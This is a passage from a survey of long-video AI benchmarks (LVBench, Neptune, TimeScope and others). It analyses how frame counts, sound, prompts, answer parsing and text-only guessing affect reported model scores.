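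The start and end times allow researchers to check whether a system looked in the right place. *WorldMM* (2025) presents a system that first writes descriptions of a video at several time scales and then retrieves the parts that seem relevant to a question. The paper measures how much the retrieved parts overlap with the annotated ones, with the formula ActivityNet uses for activities. The system answered 61.9% of the LVBench questions correctly, but its average overlap was only 9.6%, and none of the seven methods it was compared with got above 4.6%. The overlap is low partly because the clues are short. If a system retrieves five minutes around a ten-second clue, it has found the evidence, but the overlap is only about 3%. But with overlap this low, it is unclear how many of the correct answers came from the right part of the video.

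### What the first LVBench scores measured

The web page for *LVBench: An Extreme Long Video Understanding Benchmark* listed eight models in June 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro was first with 33.1%, and six of the others scored between 22% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. People scored 94.4%. Several things besides poor understanding of the videos held the models' scores down.

Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to pick an option in 20.9% of its replies. Wang and colleagues checked by hand that the options for those questions included a right answer. The model was right on about 42% of the questions it did answer, and choosing at random on the rest would have raised its total score to about 38%.

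Two other models, MovieChat and LWM, showed a strong preference for option A whatever the question. A model that always chooses A will score close to 25% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, so its score doesn't measure understanding. Wang and colleagues suspect that these models could process long videos but were trained on too few examples of instructions paired with them.

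Marking a refusal as wrong is fair, because a user who asks about a film wants an answer. But the scoring also rewards guessing, because a model that declines to answer when it has found nothing does worse than one that picks a letter at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 33.1% therefore depends on both how well it understood the videos and how often it chose an answer.

The inputs differed as well. Google's public interface for Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted at most an hour of video, which is shorter than the average LVBench video. GPT-4o scored 27.0% with ten frames per video, or one every seven minutes. In the later version of their paper, Wang and colleagues report 48.9% for a GPT-4o model from November 2024. They gave models of this type a fixed number of frames, such as 32 or 96, so some of the 22-point rise may come from the extra frames.

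By 2025 models followed the instructions better and scored much higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 67.4%, ahead of Seed1.5-VL-Thinking with 64.6%, and the best openly available models were near 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still 27 points below the human baseline. It got 72.1% on recordings of events, where people got 87.4%, but only 54.3% on documentaries, where people got 89.8% and Seed1.5-VL got 67.5%. Its low score on documentaries is therefore probably due to something particular to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's score also varies with the test setup, and it got 57.0% in *WorldMM*'s comparison.

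### Frames and missing sound

The experiment started with the run without frames and went up to one frame per second. Accuracy rose a little between 1 and 8 frames, and by far the most between 50 frames and one frame per second.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the questions need dense visual input to resolve connections over long stretches of video. But the gain could have a simpler explanation, since a model could do much better just by seeing short events it had missed, without connecting anything over an hour. In an average LVBench video, 50 frames are 82 seconds apart, so a ten-second event has about a 12% chance of appearing in one of them. At one frame per second, it appears in about ten. Going from 50 frames to one frame per second is also the biggest step in the experiment, with about 82 times as many frames, while going from 8 to 50 is only a sixfold increase. If the gain came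 mainly from catching brief events, it should be largest for questions with short clues, so breaking down accuracy by clue duration would help to tell the two explanations apart.

Wang and colleagues left sound out of LVBench because most models could not process it, and they name this as a limitation. It matters more for some of the uses they have in mind, such as discussing films and commenting on live sport. On Video-MME, subtitles raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on long sports videos by 19 points. Wang and colleagues selected videos that make sense without sound, so LVBench is fair to models that process only images, but it does not test whether a model can follow what people say.

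Like Kinetics, LVBench relies on YouTube links. Wang and colleagues keep copies of the 103 videos and can share them if the original creators agree. LVBench is still in use, for example in *Caption-once, Frames-on-Demand* (2026).

### Where the five tests differ

All five tests give fixed answer options for most or all of their questions, and people checked the questions or answers in each one. The tests differ in nearly everything else that affects a score.

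| Feature | Video-MME | LongVideoBench | MLVU | HourVideo | LVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footage | YouTube, 30 categories | Online channels, 10 categories | Films, sport, surveillance, games and others | First-person daily life | YouTube, 6 categories |
| Videos | 900 | 3,763 | 1,730 | 500 | 103 |
| Average length | 17 minutes | 8 minutes | 15 minutes | 46 minutes | 68 minutes |
| Questions | 2,700 | 6,678 | 3,102 | 12,976 | 1,549 |
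| Options | 4 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 6; two tasks in free text | 5 | 4 |
| Who wrote the questions | Researchers | Trained annotators | Annotators, partly from existing labels | Mostly GPT-4, with human revision | Annotators |
| Removed after a text-only test | Questions one model could answer | None reported | None reported | Questions either of two models got right | Questions both of two models got right |
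| Evidence marked | Certificates for a sample | Frame of each moment | Position of the relevant clip | None reported | Clue duration for each question |
| Speech | Subtitles and sound | Subtitles | None | None | None |
| Human baseline | None reported | None reported | None reported | 85.0% | 94.4% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2024 results suggest how much these choices matter. The model scored 67.4% on the long videos of Video-MME and 37.3% on HourVideo, or about 57% and 22% after a correction for guessing. Video length and the number of frames cannot explain that gap, because the videos average 41 and 46 minutes and the model received one frame every two seconds in both tests.

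HourVideo is probably harder for models because of its questions and footage. It asks about distances, routes and the time between events, and its stricter filter removed more of the questions that a model could guess. Its recordings are unedited footage from a single camera in ordinary rooms, whereas YouTube videos usually have cuts, close-ups and captions that draw attention to what is important.

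## Neptune: questions drafted by models, answers graded as free text

Writing good questions about a long video takes time because someone has to watch it first. HourVideo took hundreds of hours of human work, even with GPT-4 drafting most of the questions. In *Neptune*, a benchmark from Google, Nagrani, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the time needed for much shorter videos and found that people took 19 minutes to write each question and answer by hand. In a blog post with the same title, Nagrani and Weyand (2024) add that people also find it hard to keep thinking up varied questions that can't be answered from a few frames.

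The team therefore had models draft nearly everything and people check the drafts. Language models also wrote EgoSchema's questions, but from narrations that people had typed. For Neptune, models described the videos too, so the method works on any YouTube video.

### How the models draft a question

The videos come from YT-Temporal-1Bn, a large YouTube collection chosen because the speech closely matches the picture. Because such a collection contains many people talking to the camera, the team removed any video in which more than 30% of frames showed a face looking at the camera and filling over a fifth of the picture's height. They also removed nearly static videos, gaming and animation, then sampled the rest for a variety of subjects and people.

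Next they collected four kinds of information about each video. PaLI-3, a Google model that describes images, generated a caption for one frame per second, and YouTube's software transcribed the speech. The team also collected the title and description, and the shot boundaries, where one camera shot ends and the next begins.

Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, summarized the frame captions for each shot, listed up to five topics from the transcript and assigned every shot to a topic. Neighbouring shots on the same topic became a segment. For each segment, the model wrote one caption covering what was said and shown, plus a separate note of the visual details that supported the caption.

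A language model then received these captions, without the video, and wrote questions and answers. A second request produced six wrong options per question. The prompt includes a warning against options that give the answer away. In one of its bad examples, a question about a man's mood, the right answer (he is overjoyed with his gift) is the only cheerful option. The prompt also specifies wrong options about as long as the right answer, whereas EgoSchema's prompt specified longer wrong options. In the finished set, right answers average 29.5 words and wrong ones 29.0.

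To remove questions that were still easy to guess, Gemini 1.0 Pro ranked the options three times without seeing the video. The team discarded the question if the right answer came first at least twice. If a model has a chance *p* of guessing right on each try, and the tries are independent, the rule removes a question with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

Random guessing among five options (*p* = 0.2) gets at least two of three tries right 10% of the time, so the filter removes few good questions by chance. If clues in the wording raise *p* to 0.6, it removes 65%. Filtering on a single try would have removed 20% and 60%, respectively. But three tries by one model are not really independent, and a question stays in the test if Gemini 1.0 Pro fails to use its clue every time.

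### What the human checkers did

People reviewed the questions only after these steps. A rater first discarded unsuitable questions. For the rest, the rater marked whether a viewer needed the sound, the picture or both, corrected the answer, and picked the four hardest of the six wrong options. A second rater checked the result. The team ran this process twice, so four people looked at each question. Some of their corrections made questions guessable again, so the team then repeated the text-only filter.

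Raters rejected 65% of the questions according to the paper's main text, and 7,762 of 11,030 (70%) according to its appendix. The share of counting questions shrank most, because the model often generated trivial ones, such as how many times a speaker says a certain word.

Checking took 10.3 minutes per question, compared with 19.0 for writing one by hand, and Nagrani and colleagues conclude that their method roughly halves the work. The published description doesn't make clear whether 10.3 minutes is the total for each question they kept or the time per draft. The conclusion holds if it is the total. If it is the time per draft, the method is slower than writing by hand, because raters went through about 3.4 drafts for every question kept, or 35 minutes of checking.

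Neptune has 3,268 questions about 2,405 videos, which total 100 hours. No video is longer than 15 minutes, and only 305 last more than five. The average is two and a half minutes, shorter than an EgoSchema clip. The most common questions ask about the order of events, followed by those that ask for a summary.

### How much comes from the speech

Raters marked almost half of the questions as answerable from sound alone. The team removed these and more of the guessable questions to make a harder subset, NEPTUNE-MMH, with 1,171 questions about 1,000 videos. They then tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with different parts of each video. Random guessing would score 20%.

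| What Gemini 1.5 Pro received | All of Neptune | NEPTUNE-MMH |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 51.5% | 41.8% |
| Transcript | 76.7% | 65.8% |
| Middle frame | 55.6% | 51.8% |
| 8 frames | 63.8% | 60.0% |
| 150 frames | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| One frame per second | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| One frame per second and transcript | 80.7% | 75.3% |

On the full set, scores were almost eight points higher with the transcript alone than with the frames alone. On the NEPTUNE-MMH subset, the two scores were level, and using both inputs together added about ten points. The subset is therefore the better test of whether a model uses the frames, although many of its questions can still be answered from the transcript.

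Even after two rounds of the text-only filter, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer model from the same family, answered half of the questions without the video (first row). Corrected for guessing, it scored about 39% with no video and 76% with all inputs, so about half of its corrected score did not require the video. The same calculation for EgoSchema, with different models, gave about two thirds. Neptune seems to be an improvement, but a smaller one than the extra filtering might suggest.

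Some kinds of question are much easier to guess than others. BLIP-2, a model for still images, saw only the middle frame of each video and correctly answered 71.9% of the questions about what the video's creator wanted to convey. There are probably only 32 of those questions, and a person could guess many of the answers from the subject alone. On questions about the order of events, BLIP-2 scored 25.0%, close to chance.

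### Do Neptune's questions need more frames?

The number of frames at which a model's score stops rising roughly indicates how much of the video a benchmark's questions require. On EgoSchema, Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped improving after 16 frames, or about one every 11 seconds. In *Video-Index*, an audit of 115 video benchmarks, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, also plateaued on EgoSchema, scoring 78% with both 32 and 128 frames.

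On Neptune, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving up to 150 frames according to the main text, but the appendix puts the plateau at around 50. Going from 8 frames to 150 added only 5.5 points. Neptune probably needs more frames than EgoSchema, but the difference is smaller than 150 frames versus 16.

Nagrani and colleagues also compare Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores when it sees only the first frame, 54.3% on EgoSchema and 42.3% on Neptune, and take the gap as a sign that EgoSchema depends more on single images. The comparison is weak because, as they point out elsewhere, YouTube videos often open with a blank screen or a title. EgoSchema's clips come from the middle of someone's day and have no title cards. Given the middle frame instead, the model scored 55.6% on Neptune, slightly more than its first-frame score on EgoSchema. Even with no frame, it scored 51.5% on Neptune, more than with the first frame.

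Their other measure is a version of the temporal certificate. EgoSchema had people measure it, but Nagrani and colleagues object that this ignores the effort of finding the footage, depends on the annotator's judgment and requires trained people. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro instead. They showed the model a short stretch from the middle of the video, then lengthened the stretch and raised the frame rate until the model answered correctly. They ran it twice more to check that the correct answer was not a fluke.

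On 129 questions from each benchmark, Gemini needed an average of 5.39 frames (21 seconds of video) to pick the correct answer for Neptune and 1.6 frames (9 seconds) for EgoSchema. People had needed about 100 seconds for EgoSchema, but they had to be convinced of the answer, not just pick it.

The model's version also has a flaw, because the stretch always grows outward from the middle. If the answer to a question appears only in the last two seconds of a two-minute video, the stretch must cover the whole video to include them, and the certificate is 120 seconds, whereas two seconds of evidence in the middle would give a certificate of about two seconds. The measure therefore depends on where the evidence is as well as how much of it a question needs. Neptune's higher average could partly reflect events that are further from the middle, or questions that are harder to guess.

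### Grading answers in free text

All the scores above come from multiple-choice questions, where the options can help a model. Neptune can also be used without options, in which case the model writes its own answer and a grader compares it with the reference answer. This comparison is harder than it was for ActivityNet-QA, where answers had at most five words.

Older automatic graders, such as CIDEr and ROUGE-L, measure how many words or short word sequences two texts share, so they can give a wrong answer a high score. One Neptune question asks in what order a video introduces a wallet, describes its features and gives care instructions. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly put the care instructions before the features, but its answer uses exactly the same words as the reference. These graders can also give a correct answer a low score because it is worded differently. For example, saying that a kitchen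 tool "doesn't make the cauliflower mushy" means the same as saying that it prevents the cauliflower from becoming mushy, but the wording differs.

A large language model such as ChatGPT can recognize both cases, but its owner can change it at any time, so scores from different years may not be comparable. Nagrani and colleagues wanted a grader that stays the same. They started from the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open Google language model. They trained it further on BEM, a public collection of human judgments about whether two answers to a question on a Wikipedia article are equivalent. None of this training involved Neptune or any video. They call the result GEM, the Gemma Equivalence Metric.

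GEM receives the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, with instructions to accept the candidate if it has all the relevant information in the reference and adds nothing misleading or excessive. It computes a probability for "true", and the candidate passes if that probability is above a fixed threshold.

To see how well GEM agrees with people, the team collected 292 answers from three models to 97 Neptune questions. People scored each answer from 0 to 1 without knowing which model had written it. The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of answers accepted by a grader that are right) and recall (the share of right answers that the grader accepts).

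| Grader | F1 score |
|---|---|
| CIDEr | 56.4 |
| ROUGE-L | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2, without further training | 70.3 |
| GEM | 71.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as grader | 72.8 |

People gave 85 of the 292 answers more than half marks, so a grader that accepted every answer would get an F1 of about 45. CIDEr scores only 11 points higher. GEM is clearly better than the word-counting methods, but its extra training added just 0.9 points, which is well within the noise for 292 answers. The team also chose the threshold on the same answers, so GEM's score of 71.2 is probably slightly too high.

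With an F1 of 71.2, GEM also makes many mistakes. If precision and recall were equal, it would accept about 60 of the 85 right answers, along with about 25 wrong ones. Although GEM rejected the wallet answer, Nagrani and colleagues found that it often accepts a list that has the right events in the wrong order. Questions about order are the most common type in Neptune, so free-text scores on them are probably too high.

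Without the answer options, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score dropped from 80.7% to 44.9% with frames and transcript, from 68.9% to 25.4% with frames alone, and from 51.5% to 12.1% with no video. The last drop is the most useful, because it suggests that the model's success without the video came mostly from comparing the options. The other two are harder to interpret, because producing every detail in a 30-word reference answer is harder than recognizing it, and a model that understood the video well might still lose many points.

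Adding the frames to the transcript left the free-text score unchanged at 44.9% on the full set but raised it from 31.2% to 34.9% on NEPTUNE-MMH.

### Does a test built with Gemini favour Gemini?

Neptune used Gemini 1.0 Pro to write the captions behind its questions and to run the text-only filter. The questions might be easier for a later Gemini model than for a rival, because it picks out the same details in a video or phrases answers the same way. But the filter could also make them harder for Gemini models, since it removed questions that a Gemini model could guess.

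Nagrani and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against a large bias. First, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 80.2% on the full set with 8 frames and the transcript, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.0% with one frame per second and the transcript. Second, they had raters write 270 questions from scratch about 193 of the videos. Answering in free text with the transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 44.4% on these questions and 45.1% on the pipeline's questions about the same videos. Without the transcript, it scored 24.8% and 27.7%, respectively.

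With 270 questions, each score has a margin of error of about six points, so a bias of a few points could go unnoticed. A better test would be whether Gemini's lead over a strong rival shrinks on the human-written questions. However, the three other models tested on both sets all scored below 15%, too low to show much, and Neptune does not report GPT-4o's score on the human-written set. GPT-4o's near tie with Gemini on the full set is stronger evidence, particularly as GPT-4o had fewer frames, though nobody knows what the gap would be on an unbiased test of the same difficulty.

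Gemini scored about 20 points higher on the human-written questions with the transcript than without it, so Neptune's heavy dependence on speech comes largely from its choice of videos rather than from having models write the questions.

Later results also count against a strong bias. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its next generation of models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3% on Neptune and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 85.2% with the same prompt and frames. GPT-4.1 beat the other five Gemini models in the comparison. The report compares the two leading models on 14 video measures, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead is smallest on Neptune. But the small lead may only mean that Neptune was becoming so easy that good models scored similarly. All seven scores lie between 78.7% and 87.3%, and Nagrani and colleagues do not report a human baseline, so it is hard to know how much room was left for improvement.

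### Neptune since 2025

*VMDT* (2025), which tests how trustworthy video models are, gives the models no sound, so it reuses questions from NEPTUNE-MMH. It also drops all videos over three minutes, which removes most of what made Neptune a long-video test.

The audit by Song and colleagues is little help in judging Neptune. One of its methods, which answers a question by copying the answer to the most similar earlier question, scored 45.9 points above chance. That looks damaging, but the test used 5,000 Neptune items, and the full set has only 3,268 questions. The same questions probably appeared more than once, because the subsets overlap, and in that case the method was mostly copying an answer to the identical question. The audit also reports scores for Neptune without the video, but these seem to rest on fewer than 20 questions.

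Song and colleagues found that an attack using no visual input came within five points of the score with video on 19% of the benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34% of those released in 2025 and 2026. They suspect that language models are part of the reason for the increase, because a question that a model writes or polishes may contain its own answer. They did not directly compare model-written benchmarks with human-written ones. Neptune's 51.5% shows that filtering and four human checks per question do not fully remove the problem.

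Neptune's repository also hosts a harder successor, *MINERVA* (2025), with hand-written reasoning steps for its questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.6% on MINERVA, about 20 points lower than on Neptune. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) tested a new system on five long-video benchmarks, including MINERVA but not Neptune.

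## How test conditions change a score: frames, subtitles and guessing from text

Published scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on LVBench differ by more than 20 points. Wang and colleagues, who built the test, report 67.4%, Google reports 78.7% in *Gemini 2.5*, and *WorldMM* reports 57.0%. The top two models in Wang and colleagues' ranking are only 2.8 points apart, so comparing one model's score from Google with another's from Wang and colleagues could easily put the models in the wrong order.

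### Why Google's figure is higher

| Condition | Wang and colleagues (67.4%) | Google (78.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | One per second, fewer if the model cannot take the whole video | One per second, thinned to at most 1,024 |
| Sound | None | Apparently included |
| Prompt | Asks for the letter of the best option, without explanation | Wording not given |
| Reading the reply | Pattern matching, then a language model for replies that do not match | Text matching |

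The number of frames is probably not the reason. Google's cap allows one frame every four seconds for an average LVBench video. Wang and colleagues found that models did better with more frames, so their own setting, which used more, should have produced higher scores.

Sound is a better candidate, because most of the videos have a soundtrack. In *VideoNexus*, Long, Zheng and colleagues (2026) transcribed the speech and checked whether any of it fell within the stretch of video that LVBench's annotators had marked as the evidence for each question. Of the 1,361 questions they could check, 1,077 have speech in that stretch. The speech may not contain the answer, but a narrator who names a person or a place makes many questions easier.

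The prompt may matter too, because a model that must reply with only a letter cannot work through the question in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro can also reason before it replies, but neither description of the LVBench test gives the reasoning setting or the image resolution, so the published details don't establish the cause. To find it, someone would have to run the model under both set-ups, changing one condition at a time.

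Google's scores are higher for other models as well.

| Model | Wang and colleagues | Google | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1% | 65.7% | 32.6 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.6% | 61.8% | 13.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 78.7% | 11.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.7% | 62.7% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.1% | 63.4% | 3.3 points |

GPT-4.1 takes images but not sound, and it has the smallest difference, which fits the idea that sound explains the differences. Gemini 1.5 Pro is three points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash in Google's figures but 24 points behind it in Wang and colleagues'. Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusals to choose an option explain only about five of the missing points. Google also tested a version labelled 002, which may be newer than the one Wang and colleagues used.

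These differences can determine whether a new method seems to work. *MR. Video* (2025) presents a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Wang and colleagues list it at 60.8%, twelve points above the plain model. Google reports 61.8% for the plain model, which would mean the system adds nothing.

### Frames and resolution

Benchmark papers often give each model a different number of frames. In *MMR-V* (2025), a test of reasoning about videos, GPT-5 received 32 frames per video, the older GPT-4o received 300, and Gemini 2.0 Flash received up to 512. The team also ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on 16 frames for a fair comparison with its reasoning version, which had also received 16.

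More frames usually help on long videos. Long and colleagues calculated how often evenly spaced frames would capture the marked evidence in LVBench, where the median stretch of evidence lasts 17 seconds and 30% of stretches last five seconds or less.

| Frames per video | Questions with at least one frame of the evidence |
|---|---|
| 64 | 45.9% |
| 384 | 72.8% |
| Up to 1,024 | 80.7% |
| Up to 2,048 | 82.8% |

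Even one frame per second would reach only 83.7% of the stretches, because the annotators marked 250 of them as a single instant. A missed stretch does not always mean a wrong answer, since the same fact may appear elsewhere in the video.

Extra frames help only if the model can use them. In *V2P-Bench* (2025), the score of LLaVA-Video-7B, a small open model, rose from 50.2% with 4 frames to 54.8% with 128, but on the long videos it rose only from 45.7% to 46.5%. Song and colleagues tested larger numbers of frames on 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes. Scores on 18 of them rose by five points or more, and nine were still rising at 600 frames.

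Higher resolution also tends to help, but it uses tokens that could go to more frames. *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* (Baddepudi, Yang and Lučić, 2025) reports that the model scored 85.2% on Video-MME at the normal setting and 84.7% at low resolution. That loss is small for the tokens saved, but Video-MME may contain few questions about fine print. When Song and colleagues varied resolution and frame rate separately for a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, sharper frames helped more on 11 benchmarks and denser sampling helped more on three. Sharper frames mattered for slides and endoscopy footage, where the relevant details are small.

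### Speech, prompts and reading the answer

Subtitles nearly always raise a score, by an amount that depends on how much of the evidence is in the speech. With subtitles, Gemini 1.5 Pro gained ten points on Video-MME's long videos and one point on LongVideoBench. Long and colleagues cite GPT-5 scores on LVBench of 60.1% with 384 frames and 66.5% with subtitles added. Subtitles can also show a system where to look. VideoSeek, which uses GPT-5 to choose the frames it inspects, read 92 frames per question without subtitles and 27 with them, yet its score rose from 68.4% to 76.7%.

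The wording and layout of the prompt have less predictable effects. *MR. Video* puts the time in seconds beside every frame because LVBench questions are often about a particular moment. Without these times, a model given only some of the frames has to estimate when each one occurred. The order of the answer options also affects scores, although it carries no information. Song and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the same questions with the options in eight different orders. The gap between its best and worst scores was typically five points, and on the median benchmark its chosen answer changed on 37% of the questions.

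Errors can also occur when the answer is read from the model's reply. A program usually searches the reply for a letter, so a poorly written search pattern can count "A man enters first, which makes it B" as A. Such mistakes mostly lower a score. A language model that reads the replies will read some of these answers correctly, but it may also guess at what a vague reply meant.

Scores vary somewhat even when every condition stays the same. Long and colleagues ran their baseline twice on 55 LVBench questions at identical settings, and seven answers changed. Most such changes cancel out across a full test, but a one-point difference between two single runs means little.

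### How much models can answer without the video

Three models from 2025 scored close to the chance level of 25% on LVBench when Wang and colleagues tested them without any frames. But Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.5% when Long and colleagues repeated this text-only check in November 2026. The same model scored 85.0% with up to 2,048 frames and sound, so about a quarter of its above-chance score did not require the video.

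The text-only score may have risen because newer models are better at spotting implausible options. LVBench has been public since 2024, so they may also have been trained on its questions. Google describes several ways of removing benchmark material from the training data of its Gemini 2.5 models, including a search for text with a similar meaning, but calls leakage "a persistent challenge". A text-only baseline therefore needs a date and a model name. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a test on first-person recordings, reports a text-only score of 23.8%, where chance is 25%. That is reassuring, but the score comes from Qwen3-8B, a small model that may miss clues a larger one would find.

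Song and colleagues ran such checks on 115 multiple-choice benchmarks, usually with 300 questions from each. Their reference was Gemini 3.5 Flash's score with 32 frames, or with 128 if it did no better than chance with 32. They then tried to match this score with less and less complete versions of the input. They say a benchmark "breaks" at the first level where the best attempt comes within five points of the reference.

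| What the model receives | Benchmarks that break at this level |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 17 |
| Question and options | 13 |
| Other questions from the benchmark and their answers | 5 |
| One frame, or captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| 32 shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| No attempt succeeds | 38 |

The count of 27 is probably too harsh. Captions of 32 frames describe much of what happens in a video, so a model that answers from them is still using much of the video's content. Models given one frame came within five points of the reference score on only 8 of 78 benchmarks. Some of the attempts also used Claude Opus 5, a strong model, while the reference score came from a lighter one. A stronger reference model might have left more benchmarks unbroken.

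Models typically kept 96% of their accuracy on the 51 benchmarks in this comparison when the frames were shuffled. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses, and a model may be able to work out the original order, as people can. Even so, few questions in these benchmarks depend on the direction of a change.

The detailed scores, apparently from Gemini 3.5 Flash, show that well-known tests differ in how much they depend on the video. The last column is the above-chance score without video divided by the above-chance score with 32 frames.

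| Benchmark | Chance | No video | One frame | 32 frames | Share available without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLVU | 25% | 57.0% | 56.7% | 64.6% | 81% |
| LongVideoBench | 21% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 60.4% | 80% |
| Video-MME | 25% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 70.2% | 70% |
| EgoSchema | 20% | 56.7% | 62.7% | 77.0% | 64% |
| LVBench | 25% | 37.3% | 38.3% | 45.6% | 60% |
| MVBench | 29% | 46.0% | 53.7% | 68.9% | 43% |
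| TVBench | 33% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 62.8% | 25% |
| TOMATO | 20% | 19.0% | 22.3% | 43.4% | None |
| TimeBlind | About 50% | 47.5% | 49.2% | 70.9% | None |

With 300 questions, each score has a margin of error of five or six points. For LVBench, the share available without video is 60% in this audit but about a quarter in Long and colleagues' test, mainly because the audit's 32 frames show so little of an hour-long video. The high shares for MLVU and LongVideoBench may be exaggerated for the same reason.

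Scores depend most clearly on the video in the bottom three tests, which were all designed to require information over time. According to *TempCore* (Ok and Lee, 2025), the 2024 work on TVBench showed that models could solve most MVBench tasks without reasoning about time. On *TimeBlind* (2026), GPT-5 scored 77.3% with one frame per second, 52.2% with one random frame, 49.6% with shuffled frames and 47.3% with no video. On the test's strictest measure, its score fell from 46.3% with one frame per second to between 1.5% and 4.5% in the other three conditions.

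Ok and Lee asked instead whether it matters which frames a model sees. They used an image-matching program to rank every frame of a video by how well it fitted the question and the correct answer. Eight small models then answered once from the 32 best-matching frames and once from the 32 worst. They called a question sensitive if at least two more models got it right with the best frames than with the worst. The share of sensitive questions was 5.6% on MVBench, 30% on Video-MME and 36.0% on MLVU. Across six benchmarks, only 5.5% to 31% of questions were sensitive and also needed some visual input.

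These shares measure how easily the evidence can be missed, and a question can require the whole video without being sensitive. For example, almost any frames from the kitchen may be enough to tell what someone cooked. The models were also weak, averaging about 39% on EgoSchema even with the best frames, and a model that fails in both conditions shows no sensitivity. MLVU does well on this check but badly in the table above, so a single check is not enough to judge a benchmark.

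Song and colleagues also built a test, Video-Index, from questions that passed their checks. They removed everything that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from the text or a single frame, along with questions that a smaller version could answer from 32 frames, and then took 840 of the hardest remaining questions. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 9.5% on these, partly because of how they were selected. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8% with up to 512 frames, and tools for choosing and enlarging frames added about 20 points on matched questions. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 79.3% with tools. Human volunteers scored 55.0%, perhaps because selecting the hardest questions also picks up ambiguous ones and ones with wrong answers in the key. Claude Opus 5 had checked the key against the frames, which could favour that model, though it did not come first.

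### Inserting clips into long videos: TimeScope

In tests such as Video-MME, length and difficulty change together. Hugging Face's *TimeScope* (2025) was an attempt to separate them by a company that hosts open models and datasets. Its designers take a base video of between one minute and eight hours, such as a lecture or a documentary, and insert one or more clips of 5 to 10 seconds at random positions. The questions concern only the inserted clips, so the same question can accompany a short or a very long video. There are three tasks:

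- Localized retrieval asks for a fact from an inserted clip, such as which mode of transport it shows. One well-placed frame should be enough.
- Information synthesis uses two to four clips that each display a "secret word". The model has to report all the words in order.
- Fine-grained temporal perception asks about movement, such as how many times a man swings his axe, and needs several frames from the same clip.

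Suppose a model receives 256 evenly spaced frames, which Hugging Face describes as about the most that models usually receive in training. In a one-hour video, the frames are 14 seconds apart, so a ten-second clip has a 71% chance of containing one. If three words appear in separate ten-second clips, the chance of catching all three is about 36%. The model can't count axe swings in a clip that short, because the clip contains at most one frame. In an eight-hour video, the chance of catching a given ten-second clip falls to 9%.

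In the first results, from July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that kept strong accuracy on videos longer than an hour. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, was good at collecting the secret words but weaker at counting movements. Its 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions began to fail at about the same video length, and so did three sizes of another open model, InternVL 2.5. Hugging Face concludes that making a model bigger does not by itself let it handle longer videos. The comparison covers only models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about much larger ones.

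In later results from Song and colleagues' audit, Gemini 3.5 Flash apparently scored 40.3% on TimeScope without the video and 52.6% with 32 frames. On LongTimeScope, a companion set, it scored 29.7% without the video and only 15.7% with 32 frames, perhaps because the frames showed unrelated footage and misled it. Song and colleagues attributed 82.5% of the TimeScope errors they examined to the test set-up, presumably because 32 frames miss most of the inserted clips. In a separate run with small images, TimeScope and LongTimeScope were the only benchmarks on which scores kept rising between 512 and 1,024 frames. Both therefore reward a model for taking in more of the video, but the text-only scores suggest that some answers can be guessed without it.

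One objection to inserted clips is that finding one is much easier than following a story. If a clip of a man with an axe is inserted into a lecture, nothing in the lecture helps to explain it. As with MLVU's inserted clips, the change of scene also makes the clip easier to spot, and a system that chooses which parts to load might find it especially easily. But inserted clips let researchers change the video's length while keeping the question the same, which is almost impossible with a real story because a longer film has more plot.

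The objection weakens the conclusions we can draw from a good score more than those from a bad one. A model that can report a clip inserted into a three-hour video may still be unable to explain why a character left home. But a model that does well at ten minutes and fails at three hours misses an event it could recognize in a shorter video, and it would probably miss events in a three-hour film too.

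### What a comparable report must state

Two teams' scores are comparable only if both teams state:

- the exact model version and the date of the test
- the number of frames, the rule for choosing them, and their resolution
- whether the model received sound, subtitles or a transcript, and where the transcript came from
- the full prompt, including any timestamps, and the reasoning setting
- whether the model could choose which parts of the video to load
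- how they read the answers and counted refusals
- which questions they used, and how many times they ran them
- the same model's score without the video

Long and colleagues report most of the test conditions behind their 85.0% score on LVBench. They ran Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high reasoning setting on all 1,549 questions, with sound and one low-resolution frame per second, up to 2,048 frames. They counted invalid answers as wrong. The model scored 40.5% without the video and 87.5% with Google's agentic video processing.

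## How scores rose towards the human level

In June 2024, the best model on LVBench got 33.1% of the questions right. By September 2026, Google was reporting 88.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, not far below the 94.4% that people score. Video-MME scores rose by less, because they started much higher.

### Video-MME and LVBench since 2024

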